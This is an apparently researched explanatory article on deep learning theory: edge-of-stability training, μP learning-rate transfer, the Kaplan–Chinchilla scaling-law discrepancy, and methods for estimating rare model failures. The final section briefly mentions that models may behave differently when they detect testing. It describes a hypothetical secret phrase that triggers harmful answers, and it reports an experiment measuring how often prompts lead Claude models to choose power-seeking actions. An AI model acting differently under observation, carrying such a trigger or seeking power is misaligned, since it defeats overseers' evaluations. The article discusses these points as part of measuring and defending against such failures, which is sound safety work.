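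The team tested this "central flow" on six network designs, including image classifiers and a transformer, using gradient descent and two training methods that adjust their own step sizes. The predicted path generally stayed close to the real weights for a long time, and the theory also predicted the size of the swings. A smooth flow without the penalty drifted away from the real weights once training reached the edge. The networks were small and trained on a few thousand images or a sorting exercise, because computing the flow takes a lot of computation.

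The team also used the equations to study RMSProp, a method that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent slopes were large. They found that the penalty on curvature speeds up training, even though it diverts the weights from the steepest way downhill. When they removed the penalty from RMSProp's flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, where the method took smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly.

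The predictions were less accurate at higher learning rates, after large jumps in the loss, and in networks with abrupt bends in their internal functions. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverged partway through, which never happens in the central flow. So the theory accurately describes swings that training recovers from, but it cannot yet predict the run-ending failures that engineers most need to avoid.

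### Language models at the edge

In practice, engineers calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, so the slope and curvature vary from step to step. The sharpness of the full loss then levels off below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's own slope, averaged over batches, reaches 2/η instead. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that training with momentum also has a threshold of this kind, which depends on the batch size.

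In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the edge of stability in language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. They took over 3,000 snapshots from more than 100 training runs. From each snapshot, they simulated training at several learning rates, using a local parabolic approximation in place of the real loss. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Many snapshots were similarly close to the limit.

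The edge was common, but it disappeared when the batches were small and after a large enough cut in the learning rate, which engineers usually make near the end of training. In runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average a tenth of the actual rate. These runs did not diverge, but they ended with a higher loss.

Before running the simulations, Cai and colleagues had to correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards. In these directions λ is negative, so 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 and the parabolic approximation diverges at any learning rate. The real models had such directions throughout training but still trained without trouble, so this is a second way in which the approximation fails.

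Nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, simplified networks whose outputs are proportional to their inputs, but that there is no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. In experiments, *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) found that sharpness rises more with larger data sets, deeper networks and larger batches, and the 2021 experiments found that it rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle. These findings help predict whether a run will reach the edge, but engineers still have to measure the sharpness during training to know when.

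### Why width changes the best learning rate

With the usual settings, a learning rate that works well for a small network often fails for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes experiments on image classifiers whose width, the number of units per layer, ranged from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over this range, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest.

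The same work explains the problem with a tiny network,

f(x) = Σ vᵢuᵢx,

where the sum runs over n units. Each uᵢx is an internal feature, and the output weights vᵢ combine the features into an answer. A training step changes the weights as follows:

vᵢ → vᵢ + ηθuᵢ and uᵢ → uᵢ + ηθvᵢ,

where θ depends on the data and the current error but not on the width.

Under the usual settings, each uᵢ starts at a random value of size about 1, and each vᵢ at a random value of size about 1/√n. Changing the output weights changes the answer by ηθx Σuᵢ², which is about ηθnx, so a network 100 times as wide changes its answer 100 times as much in one step. To prevent this, an engineer can make η proportional to 1/n. But each uᵢ then changes by only about θ/(n√n), which is a thousandth of θ when n is 100 and a millionth when n is 10,000. The wide network still learns to give different answers, but its features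 hardly change.

In what researchers call the lazy regime, a network learns mainly by recombining features that it had by chance at the start, while in the rich regime the features themselves adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 200-unit network trained to imitate a three-unit network. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights had to grow a lot to produce the right answers, and they gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied the output by 30 instead, tiny changes to the weights were enough to reduce the loss.

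### How the demand for feature change fixes the exponent

Most tasks require a network to learn features, so a very wide network needs settings that keep it in the rich regime. We can write each learning rate as η = η₀·n^c, where n is the width and η₀ does not depend on it, and let the output weights start at a size of about n^(−p). We want values of c and p for which one training step changes both the features and the network's output by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as n grows.

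One step on the input weights uᵢ changes each feature by an amount proportional to ηvᵢ, or n^(c−p), which stays constant as the width n grows only if c = p. The new features change the answer by an amount proportional to η Σvᵢ². This sum has n terms of size n^(−2p), so the change is proportional to n^(c+1−2p). When c = p, this is n^(1−p), which stays constant only if p = 1. The output weights must therefore start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate for the input weights must grow in proportion to n. One step on the output weights changes the answer by an amount proportional to η Σuᵢ², or n^(c+1), so their learning rate must be proportional to 1/n (c = −1).

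This is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. According to Simon and colleagues, every way of scaling a network with its width that neither explodes nor leaves it unable to learn leads to either the lazy or the rich regime, and requiring the features to change selects μP. *Tensor Programs V* gives the exponent c for deeper networks, both for gradient descent and for Adam, a popular method that rescales each slope by its recent size:

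| Weights | c for gradient descent | c for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first layer | 1 | 0 |
| Between hidden layers | 0 | −1 |
| From the last layer to the output | −1 | −1 |

With Adam, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η, however small the weight's slope. A hidden unit adds up the effects of n such movements, where n is the width, so η must shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the learning rate for the hidden weights must fall 16-fold, while the rate for the input weights stays the same.

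### From small transformers to large ones

If the theory is right, engineers can find the best η₀ on a small network and use the table to calculate the rates for a large one, without tuning the large one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on several transformers. To find settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, the researchers tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million weights. Together, the trials took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the transferred settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned earlier version. When the researchers copied the best settings of a small model without using μP, training diverged.

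The largest test used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The team tuned the settings on a model of 40 million weights, which took 7% as much compute as training the large one. With those settings, the large model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with the original settings, and did better on most of the language tasks reported. This comparison is less clean than the one with BERT, because the two models mistakenly used different methods of tracking word positions. The transferred settings also led to frequent numerical failures until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, which the comparison model did not use. The theory of width assumes exact arithmetic, so it could not have predicted those failures.

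The theory showed that different layers need different learning rates. Without it, an engineer could measure how the best single rate falls as small networks get wider, and extend the trend. This might give a usable rate, but it wouldn't reveal that the layers need different ones. In a wide transformer with the usual settings, a single rate low enough to keep the output under control leaves the network's representations of individual words almost unchanged. In the experiments, the widest of these transformers performed worse than its μP counterpart, even at its own best learning rate.

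### Transfer across depth

The theory is less settled for depth, the number of layers. Each layer in a transformer adds its contribution to a running total, so the contributions must be smaller in a very deep network to keep the total from growing too large. If the contributions are unrelated, their total grows with the square root of the depth, and dividing each by √depth is enough. If they all point the same way, the total grows with the depth, and each must be divided by the depth. With 100 layers, the divisor is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Simon and colleagues report that both choices have stable limits at infinite depth but lead transformers to learn different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

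*Tensor Programs V* found that many settings transferred across depth in practice, but the best size for the initial weights did not. Transfer across depth also failed for transformers that rescale their signals after each layer's contribution instead of before it. Settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as randomly switching off units during training, did not transfer well even across width. This is expected, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network.

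### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

The derivation of μP concerns infinitely wide networks. It implies that the best learning rate settles as width increases, but not at what width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that it settles for deep linear networks. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does, because if a small network performed as well as a large one, nobody would need to train the large one.

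In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) made this condition exact. Let aₙ be the gap between the lowest loss achievable at width n and at infinite width, and let bₙ be the corresponding gap in the best learning rate. Near its lowest point, the graph of loss against learning rate is roughly a parabola, so using a rate that is off by bₙ raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to bₙ². Transfer is "fast" if bₙ² shrinks faster than aₙ. For example, if quadrupling the width cuts the loss gap to a quarter, it must cut the learning rate gap to less than half. They proved that, when both gaps shrink as powers of the width, tuning a small network gives better results than tuning the large one directly with the same computation if and only if transfer is fast.

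They suggest that fast transfer happens because training reduces the loss in two ways. At each step, a few directions of change account for most of the improvement, and their contribution is about the same at every width. The many remaining directions contribute more in wider networks but have little effect on the best learning rate. Measurements on transformers of different widths fit this account, but it is still a conjecture, and the pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer training method that spreads the improvement over many directions.

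Under μP, the sharpness λ quickly becomes almost the same at all widths, which would make the learning-rate limit 2/λ almost the same too. This may link μP to the edge of stability. But Ghosh and colleagues consider the connection between sharpness and the best learning rate unclear, and a rate can be stable without being the best.

### Where transfer fails

Ghosh and colleagues also found a case in which μP was not enough. When they trained two-layer networks of increasing width on an artificial task, the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192. The rate that had suited the narrower networks was clearly a poor choice for wider ones. An engineer who had tested only the narrower networks would have seen no sign of the change. The theory did not predict where it would occur either, because it guarantees only that the best rate eventually settles as width increases.

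Transfer under μP fails more often in long training runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that it works mainly in the early stages of training. To make it last longer, engineers also have to adjust weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. A plausible reason is that the derivation of μP assumes that width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed, whereas engineers usually train larger models for longer. Theorists have started to analyse what happens when width and the number of steps grow together, but so far in much simpler models, such as those in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026).

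## Scaling laws: a regularity whose conditions were found later

An engineer with a good learning rate still has to decide how large a network to train and on how much data. Developers can usually afford only one full-size run of a very large model, so they predict its result by fitting a scaling law to smaller runs. A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's error to its size, data and computation. Scaling laws often fit very well, but according to Simon and colleagues, nobody yet knows why the error follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

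### The formula and an extrapolation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Let N be the number of weights in the network and D the number of tokens in its training text. The most widely used formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q.

The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were zero, because text is not fully predictable.

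Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give two sets of constants that researchers have fitted to the same experiments. The newer set is E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, p = 0.3478 and q = 0.3658. For a network with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives

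1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153 = 2.130.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct next token, so this improvement raises the geometric mean of that probability from about 8% to 12%. The older constants also give a loss of 2.530 for the smaller network, but 2.105 for the larger one. For an infinitely large network with unlimited text, the newer constants give 1.817 and the older ones 1.693.

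Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger network has to learn from less text. The newer constants give these losses for three ways of spending the first network's budget:

| Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 2.63 |

At the best split, making the network 1% larger helps as much as the matching 1% cut in text hurts, which requires pA/N^p = qB/D^q. Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best network size grows as C^a, with a = q/(p + q). Here a is 0.51, so the network and the text should grow at almost the same rate.

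### From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a, the exponent relating the best network size to the compute budget, was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. With a = 0.73, a developer whose budget grows 100-fold should train a network 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

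In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a was 0.50, which meant that model size and the amount of training text should both grow tenfold. They used this estimate to train Chinchilla, a model with nearly 70 billion weights, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of computation. Developers had been training networks that were too large on too little text.

Hoffmann's team suspected that Kaplan's team had used the wrong learning-rate schedule. The 2020 schedule lowered the rate over a period much longer than most of the runs, so the rate hardly fell in those runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by recreating the 2020 experiment and correcting one feature after another. They used networks with 5 million to 901 million weights and two collections of web text.

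| Version of the experiment | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's computation counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This understated the compute used by roughly 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest. They had also given every network the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rises gradually. This was longer than the best training length for many small networks, which needed extra text just to finish the warm-up. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with available compute. The batch size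 was also too large for small networks, which trained for only a few hundred steps.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final version of the experiment reached about 0.50 without any decay. Hoffmann's team had corrected the advice on model size, but their explanation of the earlier result was mostly wrong.

Pearce and Song found the counting problem using only published information. Kaplan's team had excluded the embedding weights, which form a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. This table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows roughly with its cube. If n is the number of other weights, the total is about

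n + 47,491 n^(1/3).

The table accounts for half the weights when n is 10 million, but only about 1% when n is 10 billion. Pearce and Song put this relation into Hoffmann's formula, simulated networks of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and obtained an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. They also trained five tiny networks, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the table.

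### Whether a theory could have revealed the conditions

Kaplan's team could have found the counting problem in 2020 from the network's design alone, by calculating how the share of the omitted layers changes with width. They could also have found the warm-up problem by comparing the best training lengths with the 3,000 steps of warm-up. Porian and colleagues point out that one of the 2020 charts showed best training lengths close to or below that number. Kaplan's team did notice the problem with batch size. They corrected for it using an earlier model of large-batch training, and the correction moved the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

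These checks required knowledge of how networks train, but no explanation of the power law. Theorists have since derived a = 0.5 in simplified models, too late to influence the 2020 advice. The theory relating learning rates to network width, which would have given a reason not to use the same settings at every size, appeared in 2021.

All of these problems matter less as networks grow. The omitted layer accounts for a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and large networks are less sensitive to their settings. The 2020 fit therefore combined the effect of size with distortions that shrank as size increased, and extrapolated the combined trend to larger networks, where the distortions had almost disappeared.

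### Why loss might follow a power law

One explanation is geometric. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways and a network divides their range into N regions, learning one answer for each. The distance between neighbouring regions is then proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes four times as many regions when d is 2, and about a thousand times as many when d is 10. If the loss is proportional to a power of this distance, it also follows a power law in N, with a smaller exponent when d is larger.

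Another explanation assumes that text requires some skills more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1, and a network learns the n most common skills. The total frequency of the skills it lacks is then roughly proportional to n^(−(s−1)). If s is 1.5, the network has to learn four times as many skills to halve the loss from missing skills. If this explanation is right, the exponent will change with the skill frequencies, and a network may acquire a single skill abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly.

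*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a third explanation. A network of width m represents each feature of its input as a direction in an m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but language models represent many more features than that, so the directions overlap. The squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the resulting error. In a small artificial network, the loss followed this rule for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the researchers forced the network to keep its features separate, the loss depended on the frequencies, as the skills account predicts.

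Across four families of open language models, the width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this match does not show what causes the loss throughout a network. A stronger test would change the feature frequencies or the width and check whether the measured overlaps predict the new loss.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and network designs. In their account, the loss from limited text falls as D^(−1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3) if the network has the best ratio of width to depth. Different data would change the constants A and B but not the exponents. Equal exponents imply a = 0.5, as Hoffmann's team found. The two fits to Hoffmann's experiments give text exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one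 third.

### Predicting an exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the text exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting it to the curve they wanted to predict. The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as the number n of known preceding tokens grows, which they describe as n^(−γ).

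With D tokens of text, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about 1/√D. A network can therefore learn from tokens at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, which limits it to distances up to about D^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty that remains at that distance gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, so the predicted exponent was 0.141. Halving the avoidable loss, L − E, would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. When the researchers trained networks on increasing amounts of each text, the measured exponents matched the predictions, within the margin of error, over most of the range.

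This is a real prediction of an exponent, though it still required some training, because the researchers could count correlations directly but had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. The formula also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. Their tests covered distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

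The theory also suggests where its prediction should stop holding. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations weakened at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the formula is right, the exponent should change once a network has enough text to use tokens at that distance. This change could not be predicted from a line fitted to the earlier losses. Nobody has yet tested whether it occurs.

Liu and Gore argue that Cagnetta's exponents describe early training and that the exponent later rises to about one third. Cagnetta's two texts cannot show which account is right, because the predictions for them differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. A decisive experiment would train large networks for a long time on texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β).

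### How far the fits extrapolate

Some long extrapolations succeed without any accepted explanation. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law for networks that analyse particle collisions. The law predicted the loss of five later networks to within 0.66%, although they were trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any network used in the fit.

But a small error in the loss can lead to a large error in the estimated computation. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from 2.13 by 1% takes nearly 50% more computation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for constants that fitted four published sets of language-model experiments at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, these fits gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.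 Some of the difference arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

A scaling law's accuracy also depends on the form of its equation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that, in one data set, predicted the results of the runs that used the most compute from those that used less. Its average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the standard formula's error.

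Small experiments are also unreliable if researchers do not tune them well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to networks with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. Even then, separate samples of 128 runs gave very different estimates of E, which dominates the prediction for very large networks.

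### From loss to performance on tasks

Developers care less about the loss than about whether a model can answer questions or write working programs. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or improved suddenly.

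Steady gains in per-token accuracy can produce a sudden improvement on a whole task. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. When that probability rises from 50% to 70%, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. When it rises from 70% to 90%, the success rate rises to 35%. A straight line through the first two success rates would badly underestimate the third. This mechanism cannot explain why larger models do worse on some tasks.

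The details of a test can also change the trend. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different networks, wording and numbers of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared better for the same task.

One important condition seems to be the training data. Research cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. An engineer can then use the loss to choose between two designs, but not to predict which abilities a larger model will have. The comparison between designs may also fail if the engineer changes the data.

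### Repeated text and new training methods

The standard formula assumes that a network sees each piece of text about once, but developers who run out of new text repeat what they have. Under earlier laws, each repetition was worth a fixed fraction r of the one before, so endless repetition of a text was worth 1/(1 − r) fresh texts of the same length, or four if r = 0.75. These laws predict that the loss levels off, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it rose after too many repetitions.

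The likely reason is overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its examples. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for this to the formula. The penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repetitions, and it is steeper for larger networks and smaller amounts of text. When text is scarce, the network may therefore be too large under the plan that is best for fresh text.

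Knowledge of the domain can sometimes restore the power law when training data is repeated. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms and were trained on the same data 100 times. The loss of ordinary networks departed from the power law after many repetitions, but followed it again when the researchers added altered copies of the examples. A network with the symmetries of physics built in followed the power law without the altered copies.

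It is less clear whether a new training method changes the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that it does in a simplified regression problem, but left open whether this holds for large language models. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compared seven methods and found that they learned at different rates per step, but after tuning, the loss fell as D^(−1/3) for all of them. If the second result holds for large models, a better method saves a constant share of the training text, and developers can keep using the old exponent.

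### Measuring again instead of explaining

Planners may not need an explanation if they can measure again whenever the data or methods change. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise researchers to check for a scaling law in their own setting, and small runs take little compute. When model size and training text grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion weights takes about as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Chinchilla's history also supports this approach, because Hoffmann's team used new measurements to correct the earlier advice before anyone had correctly explained the old result.

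New measurements help correct an error only if they change the condition that caused it. When Porian and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment with its original settings, they got nearly the same wrong exponent, and the power law fit the results with an R² of 0.998 on one text dataset and 0.999 on the other. It fit the results of the corrected experiments no better. More runs with the original settings would have made the wrong exponent more precise. The researchers found the causes only by varying the settings they suspected.

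Developers also cannot measure again instead of extrapolating to the largest model, because they learn its loss only after paying to train it. Health officials, by contrast, received new flu figures every week and could compare them with the forecast. A fresh fit is probably enough for a small increase in size with the same data and methods, but for a 300-fold increase, the existing runs may be consistent with budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more.

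## Rare failures: estimating what tests have not shown

A scaling law predicts a network's average loss, but an average can hide rare failures. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, its loss hardly changes, yet a service that handles a billion requests a day will give a thousand such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Developers therefore need to estimate how often a model will fail in ways their tests have never shown.

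### What 10,000 successful tests rule out

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 is still plausible. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail about 300 times daily. The limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so a developer would need about three billion such tests to bring it down to one in a billion.

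Sampling is almost useless for estimating a failure rate far below 1/n, where n is the number of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the tests will almost always show zero failures, whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The 3/n limit also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the model will receive. Testing a model on ten thousand ordinary questions puts no limit on its failure rate for questions from someone trying to trick it. Models may also act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

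Two networks can have identical test scores and still differ on a new kind of input, such as the delivery firm's orange label. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and one input is 1 for an orange label and 0 otherwise. For each training example, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to that weight's input. If no parcel in the training data has an orange label, the weight for orange labels never changes from its random starting value. Two training runs with different random starts can therefore agree on every red label and disagree about orange ones. Weight decay would shrink the unused weight, but it would not help if several real patterns in the data predicted equally well and each run learned a different one.

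*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reported that models with equal test scores behaved differently under new conditions. "Underspecification" means that the training data and test score do not determine which of many models the engineers will get.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so the same query may produce 99 refusals and one set of harmful instructions. The elicitation probability can therefore be above zero even if the model has behaved well in every test so far. When the unwanted behaviour is producing a specific harmful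 sentence, researchers can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the model's word probabilities.

A large deployment will include queries that are riskier than any in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

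ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight. Setting S equal to 1/n and rearranging gives

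−ln Q(n) = C/n^k,

where C and k are constants that depend on a and b.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Increasing n tenfold then cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore include one with an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, even though the riskiest query in a test of 1,000 would probably have produced only refusals.

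Small risks add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, and used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk in much larger sets of queries. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be, and forecast how often these would lead it to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

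| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better than the bell curve, because typical queries are a poor guide to the riskiest ones, but its errors were still large. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average, although mostly about very small probabilities. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the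 bell curve, so its errors more often overstated the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can express the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

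The forecasts rest on two main assumptions. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model. The ten riskiest test queries must also lie far enough into the tail to show its shape. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because measuring the true risk in a larger one would have taken too much computation.

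Extreme value theory explains why maxima, such as the largest floods or the highest elicitation probabilities, tend to follow a certain curve, but it doesn't explain why a model fails. Suppose a secret phrase always triggers a harmful answer and appears in one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the phrase 99.9% of the time, and when it does, the ten riskiest queries in the test will contain no evidence of it. A forecast based on those ten queries may be accurate for ordinary failures and still miss this one.

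### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate the risk of rare failures from a network's internal structure. They formulate the problem as estimating

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

where D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a program that returns 1 if the output counts as a failure. They call this low probability estimation.

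They experimented on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code, English words and Spanish text. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to rank first even once under ordinary sampling.

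Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is the new one, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model fails exactly when the input contains a certain word, which normally appears in one in a million inputs. If a researcher puts the word in half of the test inputs, half the tests will fail. Each failure will count as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the average over all the tests will be 0.000001, the true failure rate.

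Both versions use the gradient of the target token's score to find inputs that make the token more likely. One adjusts the frequency of each input token separately, and the other searches for promising combinations by changing one token at a time.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not need to find an input that produces the token. They record the network's activations, which here are the numbers it computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4.3 billion combinations.

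For example, suppose the model outputs a token only when both parts have unusual values, and each unusual value occurs in one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain each value about ten times, but probably no input with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both unusual values, so the estimate is one in a million. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

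Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. For these networks, searching for examples worked better than assuming a simple structure.

That ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

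p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

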